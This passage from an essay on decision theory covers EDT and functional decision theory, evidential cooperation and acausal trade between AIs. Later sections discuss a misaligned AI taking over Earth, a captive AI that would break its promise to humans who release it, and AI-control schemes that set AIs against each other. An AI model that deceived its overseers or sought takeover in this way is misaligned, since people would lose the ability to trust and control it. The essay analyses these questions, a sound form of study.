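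However, a lesion affects the agent's choice through something she can observe before she decides, whereas two agents who reason alike are linked by the reasoning itself, and neither knows what she will conclude until she has finished. If you know that two calculators are about to compute the same sum, you may not know the answer, but you could still learn what one shows by reading the other. Similarly, an AI could know all its values and beliefs, and know that some aliens think as it does, without yet knowing whether it will help them, so its decision would still be evidence about theirs.

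The correlation would disappear only if the AI could predict its own decision before making it. Some versions of the tickle defense come close to assuming this, since they have the agent revise her beliefs about what she will do until those beliefs stop changing. So ECL needs an agent who knows herself well enough to separate her choice from her symptoms but cannot foresee the choice. This seems to describe a person who is deliberating, but it is less clear whether it describes a powerful AI that can examine its own workings.

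### XOR blackmail

Functional decision theorists have a better example against EDT. They call it XOR blackmail, after the logical operation "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. A woman has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether the rumor is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if exactly one of these is the case:

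- She has no termites, and she will pay when she gets the letter.
- She has termites, and she won't pay when she gets the letter.

The letter explains all this. She receives it. Should she pay?

Under the evidential rule, she should pay. Given the letter, paying would mean that she has no termites and refusing would mean that she has them, so she pays $1,000 to avoid the news of a $1,000,000 loss. But whether she has termites doesn't depend on whether she is the kind of person who would pay. Her disposition affects only in which cases the letter arrives. If 1 percent of houses like hers have termites, someone who would pay loses 0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $10,990 on average, while someone who would refuse loses $10,000.

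The tickle defense doesn't help, because she pays even if she knows her own mind perfectly. *New paper* (2017), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, presents this as the example's advantage over earlier ones. The example also makes EDT look dangerous for an AI to follow. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that anyone who can predict such an agent well enough can repeatedly take money from it by sending it carefully designed good news.

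Causal and functional decision theorists both refuse to pay. The functional theorist considers what would happen if her decision procedure responded differently to the letter. The predictor would have foreseen this, so she might not have received the letter, but she would have had just as many termites.

Someone can reject EDT for this reason and still accept cooperation with aliens. A distant civilization deciding whether to help may be working through the same problem as we are, whereas the termites aren't computing anything. Oesterheld deliberately doesn't choose between the non-causal theories, and he thinks superrationality works in most of them. He also lists theories that give the answers functional theorists want in medical cases but still recommend cooperating with similar reasoners. These include Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory and a modified causal theory by the philosopher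 Wolfgang Spohn.

Under EDT, it doesn't matter why an alien's choice goes with ours, but functional decision theory requires that both choices depend on the same procedure. An exact copy clearly meets this condition, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that a predictor with an imperfect model of the agent still depends on her procedure, only less so. An alien with a differently built brain who has reached a similar conclusion by a roughly similar argument is neither a copy nor a predictor, and nobody has given a rule for deciding whether it is running "the same" procedure. So EDT supports ECL wherever the evidence is strong enough, while functional decision theory supports it for aliens who reason very much as we do and leaves other cases unsettled.

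### Criticism of functional decision theory

Wolfgang Schwarz, a decision theorist, refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. Functional decision theory tells her not to pay, because blackmailers tend to leave people alone if they predict a refusal. Schwarz calls this insane, because she is already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid that. He admits that neither side can prove its judgment from neutral premises.

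He also doubts that the theory's followers do better overall. In his example, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he might never have existed, and he prefers a miserable existence to none. So the theory tells him to have children, and he ends up much worse off than a follower of CDT.

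Schwarz also objects that functional decision theory requires reasoning about mathematical impossibilities. Someone who follows the theory and cooperates has to ask what would have happened if her decision procedure had told her to defect. The procedure is a mathematical function, so she is supposing something impossible, as if 6,288 + 1,048 equaled 7,337. In ordinary logic, anything follows from an impossibility. Schwarz says that we have no good models for such suppositions, and that Yudkowsky and Soares themselves identify this as the theory's main open question. Levinstein and Soares (2020) also acknowledge in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that the theory faces new conceptual problems. We would need a way to evaluate these suppositions to know how much an alien's decision depends on ours.

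The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that the theory sometimes recommends an option that is certain to be worse than another. In his example, an agent must choose between a left box, which she can see contains a bomb, and an empty right box, which costs $100 to take. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because it predicted that she would take the right box. Functional decision theory tells her to take the left box and burn to death, because almost everyone with this policy would find no bomb and save $100. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* defends the theory against objections of this kind by emphasizing the link between the agent's procedure and the predictor's model of it. On that view, the policy is excellent even though an agent who sees the bomb has been extremely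 unlucky.

MacAskill also claims that the theory fails to recommend one box in most versions of Newcomb's problem. A predictor could be very accurate by looking at people's age, upbringing or personality, without modeling their reasoning. Her prediction would then be linked to the agent's choice only statistically, as the lesion is, and the theory would recommend taking both boxes. He adds that if a predictor's method shifted gradually from crude statistics to modeling the agent's reasoning, the theory's recommendation would have to change abruptly at some point, which he finds implausible. The same problem arises with aliens, who might resemble us in anything from broad temperament to detailed patterns of thought.

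Schwarz suggests getting cooperation by changing what agents want. If someone cares as much about her copy's prison sentence as about her own, CDT tells her to cooperate with the copy. He would rather build an agent that follows CDT and cares about others than one that follows functional decision theory and doesn't. The AI with the last one percent of its stars would then give weight to the crystal-lovers out of direct moral concern, without needing acausal cooperation as a reason.

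*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate as an impasse in which neither side will give up its intuitions. It suggests that the functional theorists, many of whom write on the forum LessWrong, are really asking what it would be best to commit to, whereas academic philosophers are asking what to do now. The answers to these questions differ most when an agent already knows something that its commitment was meant to make it ignore.

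### When the agent already knows

Under EDT, an agent's choice can't give it evidence about what it already knows. This is why the postal worker's predictions removed the reason to cooperate in the donation game. The resulting loss of influence can be calculated.

Suppose an AI estimates that the crystal-lovers are 60 percent likely to help if it makes crystals and 40 percent likely if it doesn't, so its influence on them is 0.2. It then studies how civilizations develop, perhaps by running detailed simulations, and gets a result that is 999 times as likely if the crystal-lovers help as if they don't. The result is equally strong evidence whether or not the AI makes crystals. By Bayes' rule, the 60 percent rises to 99.93 percent and the 40 percent to 99.85 percent. The AI's influence falls to about 0.0008, less than a two-hundredth of what it was. Equally strong evidence that the crystal-lovers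 won't help would have reduced the influence by the same amount.

The AI would lose 1 unit by making crystals and could gain 100 units of help, so it needed an influence above 0.01. It had a clear reason to make crystals before the study and has none afterwards, although only its knowledge has changed.

This makes ignorance valuable to an evidentialist. In Newcomb's problem with a closed box, she expects $990,000. If box B were transparent, she would take both boxes whether it was full or empty. The predictor would almost always have foreseen this and left the box empty, so she would expect about $11,000. She should therefore be willing to pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold. An AI that followed EDT would have a similar reason to avoid learning too much about aliens, at least until it had decided how to treat them.

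An updateless AI would have no such reason, because it would still make crystals after its study if that policy had looked best beforehand. Updatelessness also fixes EDT in XOR blackmail. A policy of refusing to pay is better by $990 when judged before any letter arrives, so an updateless evidentialist refuses. Functional decision theory gets a similar result by treating the response to each observation as an output of the agent's decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that its followers take only box B even when they can see the million inside, so the predictor fills it.

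An updateless agent sometimes has to give something up when it knows it will get nothing back. If the AI learns from its study that the crystal-lovers have done nothing for humans and never will, it may still have to give them its stars, for the sake of what would have happened if the study had come out differently. To someone who thinks an agent should act on everything it knows, this looks no better than taking the box with the bomb.

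The best argument for updatelessness is that agents would commit to it in advance if they could. Oesterheld finds this convincing, but it applies most clearly to an agent that had the chance to commit before it learned the facts. He says the arguments for acting updatelessly without an earlier commitment are more complicated and less well established. An updateless agent must also choose an earlier state of knowledge from which to judge its policies. Before its study, the AI didn't know what the crystal-lovers would do. Earlier still, it didn't know that it would control a galaxy. A policy that looks best from one of these points may look wasteful from the other.

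### The Evidentialist's Wager

An AI or a person can act without settling these disputes. *The Evidentialist's Wager* (MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, 2021) argues that someone who wants to do good should usually follow EDT even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be right.

Their main example is Newcomb's problem with the same 99 percent reliable predictor, but the boxes hold doses of a cure for a fatal disease instead of money. Box A contains one dose, and box B contains either ten or none. Under CDT, taking both boxes saves one more life than taking only box B. Under EDT, taking only box B saves 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives on average, and taking both saves 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.1, a difference of 8.8 lives.

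The argument then goes as follows.

1. The agent should have some confidence in EDT, since informed people disagree about it.
2. When she is unsure which theory is right, she should hedge. If much more is at stake according to one theory, she should give that theory more influence on her choice than its probability alone would suggest.
3. The world probably contains very many agents who face similar choices and reason as she does.
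4. If EDT is right, her choice is evidence about what all of them do, so the stakes grow with their number. If CDT is right, she can affect only her own boxes, so the stakes remain one life.
5. With enough such agents, she should follow EDT.

Suppose she gives EDT a probability of only 1 percent. Counting her own boxes alone, the case for taking one is worth 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives, and the case for taking both is worth 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 lives. She should take both. Now add *N* other agents, each of whom is 1 percentage point more likely to take one box if she does. Each adds 0.01 × 8.8 = 0.088 lives to what is at stake under EDT. One box comes out ahead when

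0.01 × (8.8 + 0.088*N*) > 0.99, or *N* > 1,025.

Just over a thousand weakly correlated agents would be enough. Nick Bostrom has estimated that Earth alone could support 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. MacAskill and colleagues say the argument works just as well for someone unsure whether to accept causal or functional decision theory.

The paper uses several examples to defend hedging against the view that a person should just do what the correct theory says. In one, box A is empty and box B may contain $1,000,000. It seems obvious that someone 90 percent confident in CDT should take only box B, since she loses nothing according to CDT and might gain a great deal if EDT is right. Yet CDT rates taking both boxes as equally good. In another example, before she chooses between the boxes of medicine, she could pay $5 for a book from the future that reveals the correct decision theory. With lives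 at stake, it would seem reckless not to buy the book, but neither theory recommends buying it, because each already implies a choice.

MacAskill and colleagues admit that hedging leads to a regress. To combine two theories, the agent needs a rule, and she may be unsure of that too. For instance, she might think it possible that she should just follow the theory she finds most likely. She would also be unsure of any rule for handling that uncertainty. They leave the problem unsolved and conclude only that if one should hedge, one should usually follow EDT.

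### Comparing the stakes

The calculation adds lives saved under EDT to lives saved under CDT, which assumes that a life has the same value under both. Comparing moral theories is difficult because there may be no fact about how many kept promises are worth as much as one saved life. MacAskill and colleagues think that decision theories are easier to compare. EDT and CDT use different probabilities to evaluate an act, but neither specifies what an agent should value, so a saved life can count equally under both.

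A critic could say that this choice of scale guarantees the result. Suppose we compared two versions of utilitarianism, one that maximizes total welfare and one that maximizes average welfare, by scaling them to give welfare the same value in a world with one person. In a world of a billion people, an extra unit of welfare for everyone would then count a billion times as much under the total view as under the average view. The total view would outweigh the average view almost every time, and many philosophers take that as a reason to reject the scale.

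Correlations can also lower the stakes under EDT. Imagine that an agent can give $10,000 from box A to a good charity, while box B may contain $20,000 for the same charity. Her evil twin faces the same problem with half the money, always chooses as she does, and gives to a cause where his donations cancel out hers dollar for dollar. Without the twin, $9,600 would be at stake for EDT. With him, only $4,800 is, compared with $10,000 for CDT. MacAskill and colleagues think such cases are rare.

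I find this reply only partly convincing.

It shows that the scale doesn't favor EDT by definition. But in a world with very many agents, EDT would still win nearly every time, which is what the critic objected to.

### Fanaticism and shared values

The wager also works with tiny probabilities. If the agent gave EDT a one-in-a-trillion chance of being right, about eleven trillion agents correlated at 1 percent would outweigh CDT, and Bostrom's figure for Earth is nearly a thousand times that. In an infinite universe, MacAskill and colleagues find that any probability above zero is enough. They compare the theories within ever larger regions around the agent, where the stakes under EDT keep growing and those under CDT stay fixed. Philosophers call a decision method fanatical if a tiny chance of an enormous payoff can always determine the choice. Someone who accepts fanaticism here would also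 have to follow any stranger theory with still higher stakes.

This is mainly a problem for people who are nearly certain of CDT. Philosophers are divided enough that it is reasonable to assign a 10 or 20 percent probability to CDT being wrong, and an agent who does so is not acting on a remote possibility.

*Three wagers for multiverse-wide superrationality* (Treutlein 2018) offers three wagers for the view that ECL should affect what we do. In principle, one can wager on any premise that would raise the stakes if true. For example, someone who doubts that the world is large could act as though it is, because her choice would matter far more if it were.

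But a wager on a large world, or on EDT, may favor only agents who share our values. A larger world contains more near-copies of us as well as more aliens, and under EDT our choices are evidence about the near-copies too. In Chi and Aldred's toy model with a million agents, the agent gains 97 cents by defecting under CDT and about $9.33 by cooperating under EDT, so hedging favors cooperation if she gives EDT a probability above roughly 9.4 percent. With ten times as many agents, just under 1 percent would be enough.

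If her choice is evidence only about agents who share her values, then under EDT defecting is worth $21 and cooperating 63 cents. Both theories favor defecting, with about twenty times as much at stake under EDT. The wager supports taking correlations seriously, but it supports helping aliens only if enough of those correlations are with agents whose values differ from hers.

Large stakes can also make the right choice harder to identify. A comment on *ECL potential objections and FAQ* describes someone who gives acausal influence a 10 percent chance of being real. If it isn't real, her action has an expected value of 10<sup>20</sup>. If it is, she is so unsure of the consequences that the expected value could be anywhere from −5 × 10<sup>50</sup> to 10<sup>51</sup>. Her overall estimate then ranges from about −5 × 10<sup>49</sup> to 10<sup>50</sup>, and the 10<sup>20</sup> hardly affects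 it. Ignoring ECL doesn't remove this uncertainty, because if acausal influence is real, her choice to ignore it is also evidence about distant agents.

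## Acausal trade between agents that predict each other

Unlike ECL, acausal trade doesn't require agents to reason alike. Each agent predicts how the other would act and makes its own help depend on that prediction, so two AIs with very different minds and goals could in principle reach a deal. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *acausal trade* adds that neither agent has to know that the other exists, as long as each thinks the other's existence is likely enough.

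### A deal between two AIs

Stuart Armstrong's *Acausal trade barriers* (2015) supplies payoffs for a simple case. An AI called Clippy values only paperclips, and another called Stapley values only staples. They can't affect each other. Each can make either one item of the kind it values or ten of the kind the other values. Clippy's payoff comes first:

| | Stapley makes 10 paperclips | Stapley makes 1 staple |
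|---|---|---|
| Clippy makes 10 staples | 10 / 10 | 0 / 11 |
| Clippy makes 1 paperclip | 11 / 0 | 1 / 1 |

Armstrong makes the two AIs identical apart from their goals and locations, so each can expect the other to choose as it does. If they were built differently, Clippy would have to work out the deal step by step:

1. Clippy estimates how likely it is that an AI like Stapley exists. It has never observed one, but it can reason about which creatures tend to evolve and which AIs they tend to build.
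2. It predicts how such an AI would act, by simulating it or analyzing it mathematically. LessWrong's entry suggests that it may be enough to know that Stapley is a powerful optimizer with a certain goal.
3. It asks whether Stapley's choice depends on its own. If Stapley would make a staple whatever Clippy did, Clippy should make its paperclip. It should also do so if Stapley would make paperclips whatever Clippy did, because it would then get 11 instead of 10. Clippy has a reason to make staples only if Stapley would reciprocate and would otherwise keep to staples.
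4. Stapley reasons about Clippy in the same way. If each finds that the other's policy is to reciprocate, both end up with 10 instead of 1.

Clippy would do better still by backing out at the last moment, but a good enough predictor would foresee this and make a staple.

How good does the prediction have to be? Let *e* be the probability that Stapley exists and *a* the probability that it predicts Clippy correctly. By making staples, Clippy can expect 10*ea*. By making a paperclip, it can expect 1 + 10*e*(1 − *a*). Staples are the better choice when

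*e*(2*a* − 1) > 0.1.

If Clippy is certain that Stapley exists, trade is worthwhile for Clippy only if Stapley predicts correctly more than 55 percent of the time. If Stapley is right 90 percent of the time, Clippy must think there is more than a 12.5 percent chance that Stapley exists. If Stapley exists and predicts correctly with probability *a*, Clippy's acausal influence on Stapley is 2*a* − 1. This influence comes from Stapley's skill at prediction, whereas in ECL it comes from the resemblance between agents.

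### Programs that read each other

Game theory has an exact model in which such deals work. Each player submits a computer program instead of a move, and each program reads the other's code before cooperating or defecting. If neither player could do better by submitting a different program, the two programs form a program equilibrium, a term Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004.

The simplest example is a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own, and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and if one player switches to a different program, the other player's program defects. But one extra space in either program would make both defect.

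A program that responds to what the other program does, however it is written, would be more useful. Oesterheld explains that this can lead to an endless loop, because to predict whether the second program cooperates, the first has to predict its own choice, which depends on the second. He cites work by Barasz and colleagues (2014) showing that programs can sometimes avoid this loop by looking for proofs about each other.

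Andrew Critch's *acausal normalcy* (2023) recommends a short result of this kind, called Payor's lemma. Let *x* be the statement that both AIs cooperate, and let □*x* mean that *x* is provable. Each AI cooperates if it can prove □*x* → *x*, which says that if their cooperation is provable, it happens. The argument that they cooperate takes six steps:

1. If *x* is true, then □*x* → *x* is true, as a matter of logic.
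2. So if *x* is provable, □*x* → *x* is provable too.
3. By the AIs' rule, if □*x* → *x* is provable, then *x* is true.
4. From steps 2 and 3, if *x* is provable, then *x* is true. This is the statement □*x* → *x*.
5. The first four steps prove that statement, so it is provable.
6. By the AIs' rule, *x* is true, so both cooperate.

Neither AI has simulated the other, and they can have different code as long as both follow the rule. Barasz and colleagues designed a less generous program, PrudentBot, which cooperates with programs that reciprocate but defects against a program that always cooperates, since it loses nothing by exploiting that program.

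Distant AIs lack most of what this model assumes. In the model, each player has the other's code, knows that this code will run, and knows which game they are playing. Clippy doesn't have Stapley's code. It can write down a program that Stapley might be running and prove things about it, but it can't prove that such an AI exists. Stapley would also have to guess Clippy's program correctly.

### How trade differs from ECL

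Oesterheld suggests viewing superrationality as a special case of acausal trade in which what the agents know about each other already implies that their choices correlate. Because these agents don't need to model each other in detail, he thinks humans can reason superrationally now, whereas most discussion of acausal trade concerns superintelligent AIs.

| | ECL | Acausal trade |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the partner | An agent needs to know only that some others reason as it does | Each agent needs a model of how the other decides |
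| Conditional policies | An agent doesn't make its help depend on anyone else's | Each agent helps only if the other would reciprocate |
| Learning more | Learning what the others chose removes the reason to help | Learning how the other decides makes a deal easier |
| Cheating | Pretending to help is evidence that others are pretending | Pretending to help pays if the other can't detect it |

A trade can also fail if one agent learns too much about the other. If Clippy found out that Stapley had already made ten paperclips, Clippy would be tempted to make another paperclip rather than any staples, unless it were updateless. Stapley could foresee this and make a staple instead.

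The two forms aren't sharply distinct, because an agent that adopts ECL also has to predict whether similar agents take the correlation into account.

### Uncertain partners

In his series *Acausal trade* (2017), Armstrong concluded that most of the problems with acausal trade were practical, though he had started out expecting subtle theoretical ones. The main practical problem is that a trader has to guess who its partners are.

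He gives a model with two agents, each of which can raise the other's utility by giving up some of its own. Once an agent has raised the other's utility by *x*, each further unit takes *x* units of its own, so it gives up *x*²/2 in total. If both agents are certain to exist, each raises the other's utility by 1, gives up 1/2 and has a net gain of 1/2.

If each thinks that the other exists with probability *q*, a unit of help brings an expected return of only *q*, so each stops when the next unit would mean giving up *q*. Each gives up *q*²/2 and expects *q* × *q* in return, for a net gain of *q*²/2. Armstrong calls this a "double decrease", because partners are less likely to exist and those that exist also give less. When *q* is 1/2, the gain falls to a quarter of what it was when each was certain the other existed, and when *q* is 1/10, it falls to a hundredth.

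A large number of possible partners can make up for this, though inefficiently. Suppose there are a million possible partners, each with a one in a thousand chance of existing, and helping one doesn't affect how hard it is to help another. Together they are worth as much as one partner that is certain to exist. About a thousand of them actually exist, and if all the traders knew who the others were, trade would be worth a thousand times as much. Armstrong thinks there may be so many potential agents that a lot of trade happens anyway, but he warns that a trader can only imagine its partners, so its biases can distort its picture of them.

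Unusual agents are worse off, because distant traders have only a statistical picture of which agents exist, and an agent can't tell them about itself. If few agents share its values, few traders will have done anything for those values. An unusual agent also has less reason to help others. Armstrong imagines a group of humans with a single shared goal, one of whom makes decisions in a way unrelated to how the others make theirs. If he ends up in charge by chance, he can refuse to help distant traders without losing any of the help they give, because they based their predictions on typical humans. The group can't plan to exploit this, because traders could predict the plan. If every agent were unusual enough, there would be no trade at all.

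A civilization could reduce the guesswork by simulating planets at the stage just before anyone can lock in a deal. *If we’re in a sim, it’s being used for acausal trade* points out that these simulations would contain information about who ends up with power, what they value and whether they want to trade. But running the simulations takes resources, and errors in them would weaken the link between what a partner does and what the trader predicts.

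The way an AI's goal is specified may prevent it from trading. In *Acausal trade barriers*, Armstrong changes Clippy's goal to the number of paperclips minus the number there would have been if nobody had ever switched Clippy on. Stapley can't tell whether Clippy was switched on, so the ten paperclips it makes would exist either way and cancel out of Clippy's total. If both AIs have goals of this kind, each gets about 0 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so both defect. Armstrong proposed this because some of his ideas for controlling AIs depend on the AIs working against each other.

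This assumes that the agents already know what they value. An updateless agent might judge its policies as if it did not yet know its own values, and join a deal in which all possible agents maximize a single joint utility function. Armstrong mostly sets this version aside. He asks why agents would accept a deal that gives them nothing at the time they accept it, and how much they would owe to agents that never come to exist.

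### Bargains, threats and commitment races

Other deals besides trading ten staples for ten paperclips would also leave both AIs better off. Clippy would still gain by making ten staples in return for two paperclips, and Stapley would still gain by making ten paperclips in return for two staples. They can't haggle, so each has to guess which terms the other would accept. Economists have proposed several rules for choosing one bargain, but these help only if both AIs choose the same rule.

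Each agent also has a reason to commit first. Suppose Clippy binds itself to refuse any deal that gives it less than nine tenths of the gains. If Stapley predicts this, its best option is to accept one tenth. But Stapley can make the same commitment, and if both do, there is no deal. This situation, called a commitment race, pressures agents to bind themselves before they have thought carefully.

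One proposed remedy comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player offers the other a share of $10 and neither gets anything if the other refuses. The second player always accepts offers of at least $5 and accepts lower offers only some of the time. If the first player offers $4 and would keep $6, she says yes slightly less than five times in six. He then gets a little under $5 on average, so he gains nothing by offering less than half. The drawback is that they both end up with nothing about one time in six, even if he sincerely thinks $4 is fair.

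Greater intelligence might not prevent such losses, even though any conflict leaves both sides worse off than some deal they could have made. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that an agent's best strategy while it is uncertain about the other side can differ from the one that turns out best in hindsight. A tough policy may be worth the risk of conflict when the agent chooses it.

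An agent that can predict others can also threaten them, by planning to do something they would hate unless they give it what it wants. Such a threat makes sense only if the target would work out what it was and give in. An AI might therefore avoid acausal trade altogether, or refuse to think about distant agents' demands in any detail until it was confident it could handle them. ECL carries less of this risk, because an agent using it doesn't respond to particular demands and gains nothing by committing first.

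In a funding proposal on Manifund, a site that raises money for research projects, Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and Chi Nguyen say they think even an aligned AI could lose all of humanity's resources by handling acausal interactions badly, while handling them well could multiply the value humanity creates. Among other things, they might work on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents interact that leave nobody worse off and can make conflict less harmful. For instance, an AI might adopt a surrogate goal, an extra goal that others can threaten instead of what it really cares about. Thomas Larsen, who helped fund the project, is unsure whether progress on the subject would be good or bad overall.

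### Norms instead of deals

Critch thinks people pay too much attention to deals between two particular civilizations. In his view, a civilization does better to work out what distant civilizations in general would value and produce that, so that many of them reward it. It can also influence which norms they adopt, for instance by refusing certain trades. Working out norms takes far less computation than simulating a partner, and Critch thinks moral philosophers have been doing something like it for a long time.

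Critch expects many of these norms to be familiar, especially respect for boundaries. By a boundary he means anything that roughly separates one region from another, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a fence or a national border. Respecting a boundary means getting consent from whoever is on the other side. On a cosmic scale, aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth, and civilizations we can never meet should get it before filling our region with copies of themselves. He thinks such norms would be widely acceptable because moral beings need boundaries to exist and function, and very different minds can recognize them.

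Critch admits that he doesn't fully argue for this conclusion. Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, asked him why civilizations would settle on norms instead of each working out its values and then merging its utility function with everyone else's. Dai also suspected that most participants might be misaligned AIs that other civilizations had created by accident, which would make the outcome harder to predict. Critch replied that merging is itself risky, because an agent could exaggerate its preferences to get more out of the merger. The parties would therefore first have to decide whether and how far to merge, which he considers a question about boundaries.

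Even if Critch is right about boundaries, this norm would do little for the crystal-lovers. A human-aligned AI that followed it would leave alone any aliens it met, but the AI's last stars lie inside its own region, so it could keep them for humans without crossing anyone's boundary. A reason to make crystals there would have to come from his other suggestion, that a civilization should produce what others value. Critch also doubts that acausal norms are compelling enough for AIs to discover and obey them automatically, so he doesn't offer them as a solution to AI safety.

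### Paying a misaligned AI to spare humans

The most detailed dispute about a particular trade is over whether someone far away could get a misaligned AI that has taken over Earth to spare humans by offering it something in return. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces such ideas to a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson and defends them against Nate Soares's essay *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*.

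Soares argues that an AI can cooperate with its copies without being friendly to anyone else, because it cooperates to get more of what it wants. It would defect against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, and it would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem if whoever filled them hadn't tried to predict its choice.

Suppose humans have locked up a misaligned AI that wants paperclips, and they offer to release it in return for half the universe. They study its code and decide there is a 50 percent chance it will keep the deal, so they expect to get a quarter of the universe on average. Soares expects them to get nothing, because an AI that meant to cheat would look the same to them. They would release it too, and it would make twice as many paperclips as an AI that kept the deal. Keeping the deal benefits the AI only if the humans can tell whether it will. If they understood its mind that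 well, Soares thinks they could probably build an aligned AI and wouldn't need the deal. *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that humans would have no way to punish a superintelligence for breaking its word.

Distant traders are in a better position than the captors, because they may be intelligent enough to predict the AI, and they could ask for far less than half the universe. The most obvious candidates are human-aligned AIs in other branches of the many-worlds interpretation, where humans solved the alignment problem. Aliens who care about other intelligent species might also trade. In return, these traders would make paperclips in their own regions, so the AI would need to value paperclips wherever they are made.

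Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), estimates that an AI surrounding the Sun with solar collectors would lose about 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of the Sun's output if it left a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, and says that Arnault wouldn't give it. But Arnault might well give $77 for something worth $100 to him, and the distant traders would be offering the AI something in return. The AI's total loss could be larger than Yudkowsky's figure, because an AI in a hurry might lose more from delay or from conflict with humans than from the missing sunlight.

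How much each human-aligned AI would have to give up depends on how common such AIs are across branches. If there were 99 ruined branches for every branch with a human-aligned AI, each AI would have to give up about 4.5 × 10<sup>−8</sup> of one star's output to provide sunlight for all 99 Earths. Soares thinks these AIs may be much rarer, because whether humans succeed at aligning AI may already be almost settled. If success in a given branch would take 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, there is only one surviving branch for about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> ruined ones. He roughly estimates that even if the survivors offered everything they had, they would then struggle to trade for one star per ruined branch.

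Sunlight for one planet takes far less than a whole star, though. If the survivors could trade everything they own for about one star per ruined branch, the sunlight would take only 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of what they own. So Soares's estimate rules out trading for much of the universe but leaves room for saving the people on Earth. The estimate is also very sensitive to the number of events, since with 31 more, the sunlight alone would take nearly everything the survivors own.

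Soares also objects that the survivors offering the trade don't know which AI killed their counterparts, so they may offer the wrong goods if some AIs want paperclips and others want giant gold obelisks. They might also prefer to spend the resources at home. Trading a star at home for one in a ruined branch gains them nothing if they value both equally. They gain only if they value saving the first few billion people there more than adding a little to their own already rich civilization. Soares is unsure that human values have such diminishing returns. He grants that surviving humans or aliens might do something for us, but thinks this would depend on strangers' competence and compassion after we have lost our own part of the universe.

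In another version of the argument, the AI can't tell whether it is in a simulation. One example in the debate has two AIs with different goals, one in the real world and one in a simulation that aliens run. If the simulated AI gives up a simulated planet, the aliens give it ten real ones. If the real AI gives up a planet, it gets nothing in return. An AI that thinks it equally likely to be either one gains 4.5 real planets on average by giving up a planet, so both AIs give one up. This requires that neither AI can tell the simulation apart from reality and that both believe the aliens will hand over the planets. The simulated AI doesn't have to be an exact copy of the real one.

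The same reasoning applies if a human-aligned AI has power over aliens. Suppose it finds a planet of primitive aliens that humans don't care about, and could use all the light of their sun for human purposes. The aliens have nothing to offer it, but a distant civilization that values them might produce something humans want in return for their survival. Those goods would have to be worth at least as much to humans as the light the AI gave up, which would be little if humans already had plenty of stars. The distant civilization would need to know what humans want, which is much harder to guess than a wish for paperclips. It would also have to predict whether the AI spares the aliens, because the AI has no reason to spare them in exchange for goods that would be produced anyway.

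## Which aliens' values would count

The primitive aliens on that planet survive only because a distant civilization values them. Otherwise, cooperation would give the AI no reason to leave them their sunlight. Someone with direct moral concern for the aliens would consider whether they can suffer and what they want, rather than who might offer something in return for helping them.

Oesterheld uses the example of Alice, a strict follower of CDT who would defect even against her own copy. ECL gives nobody a reason to serve her values, no matter how conscious she is or how much she can suffer. The same is true of young children, animals, and the many philosophers who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld still cares about all of them for their own sake and assumes that most people do too.

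### Conditions for counting

Oesterheld's conditions come down to four. An agent's values count in their own right if:

1. The agent cooperates on similar grounds, so that our choice is evidence about its choice. In acausal trade, it must instead predict our choice and make its help depend on the prediction.
2. It has universe-wide values.
3. We can benefit those values from where we are, by more than it costs our own.
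4. We can estimate what those values are.

A cooperator can safely leave out the values of agents who don't cooperate, because her adopting this rule is evidence only that others adopt it too, and the rule doesn't exclude her. Narrower rules are riskier. If we helped only those who could help us in return, we would have to expect other cooperators to ignore us whenever we couldn't help them.

Oesterheld gives the example of Luca, who believes that no computation can be conscious. Luca therefore doesn't care what happens in universes that consist entirely of computation, and their inhabitants can do nothing for him. But they can reason about Newcomb's problem, and they may care about his universe. Oesterheld thinks Luca should help them if he can do so with little sacrifice to his own goals, because helping them is evidence that agents he can't help will help him.

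The second condition concerns what an agent values, not what it knows. Oesterheld would include a civilization that sees no reason to believe in other universes and practices this kind of cooperation only with its neighbors, if its values extend to places it has never heard of. By contrast, an agent who cares only about never lying herself gives others nothing to promote. If she also wants less lying in the world, an AI can promote that in its own region.

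Some ideal cooperators fail the third condition. Oesterheld imagines civilizations of brilliant mathematicians who value a theorem only the first time anyone proves it. They would already know almost any theorem we proved for them, or would soon prove it themselves.

### Five cases

| Case | Does it count in its own right? | Can it gain because others care? |
|---|---|---|
| A distant civilization that values art everywhere | Yes, if it cooperates on similar grounds | Yes, if other cooperators value the same art |
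| A distant civilization that cares only about its own planet | No | Only through agents who can reach it |
| Alien animals with no power | No | Yes, if cooperators care about animals |
| An AI that replaced its alien makers | Yes, if it meets the four conditions | Yes, if cooperators share its values |
| A civilization the AI meets, which rejects such reasoning | No | Yes, if cooperators share its values or care about its welfare |

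Suppose the art lovers have never thought about acausal cooperation. They then fail the first condition, but the AI may still have reason to make the art, because some other civilization with the same taste probably does cooperate. The AI would be serving a set of values, so everyone who holds them would benefit, including those who don't cooperate.

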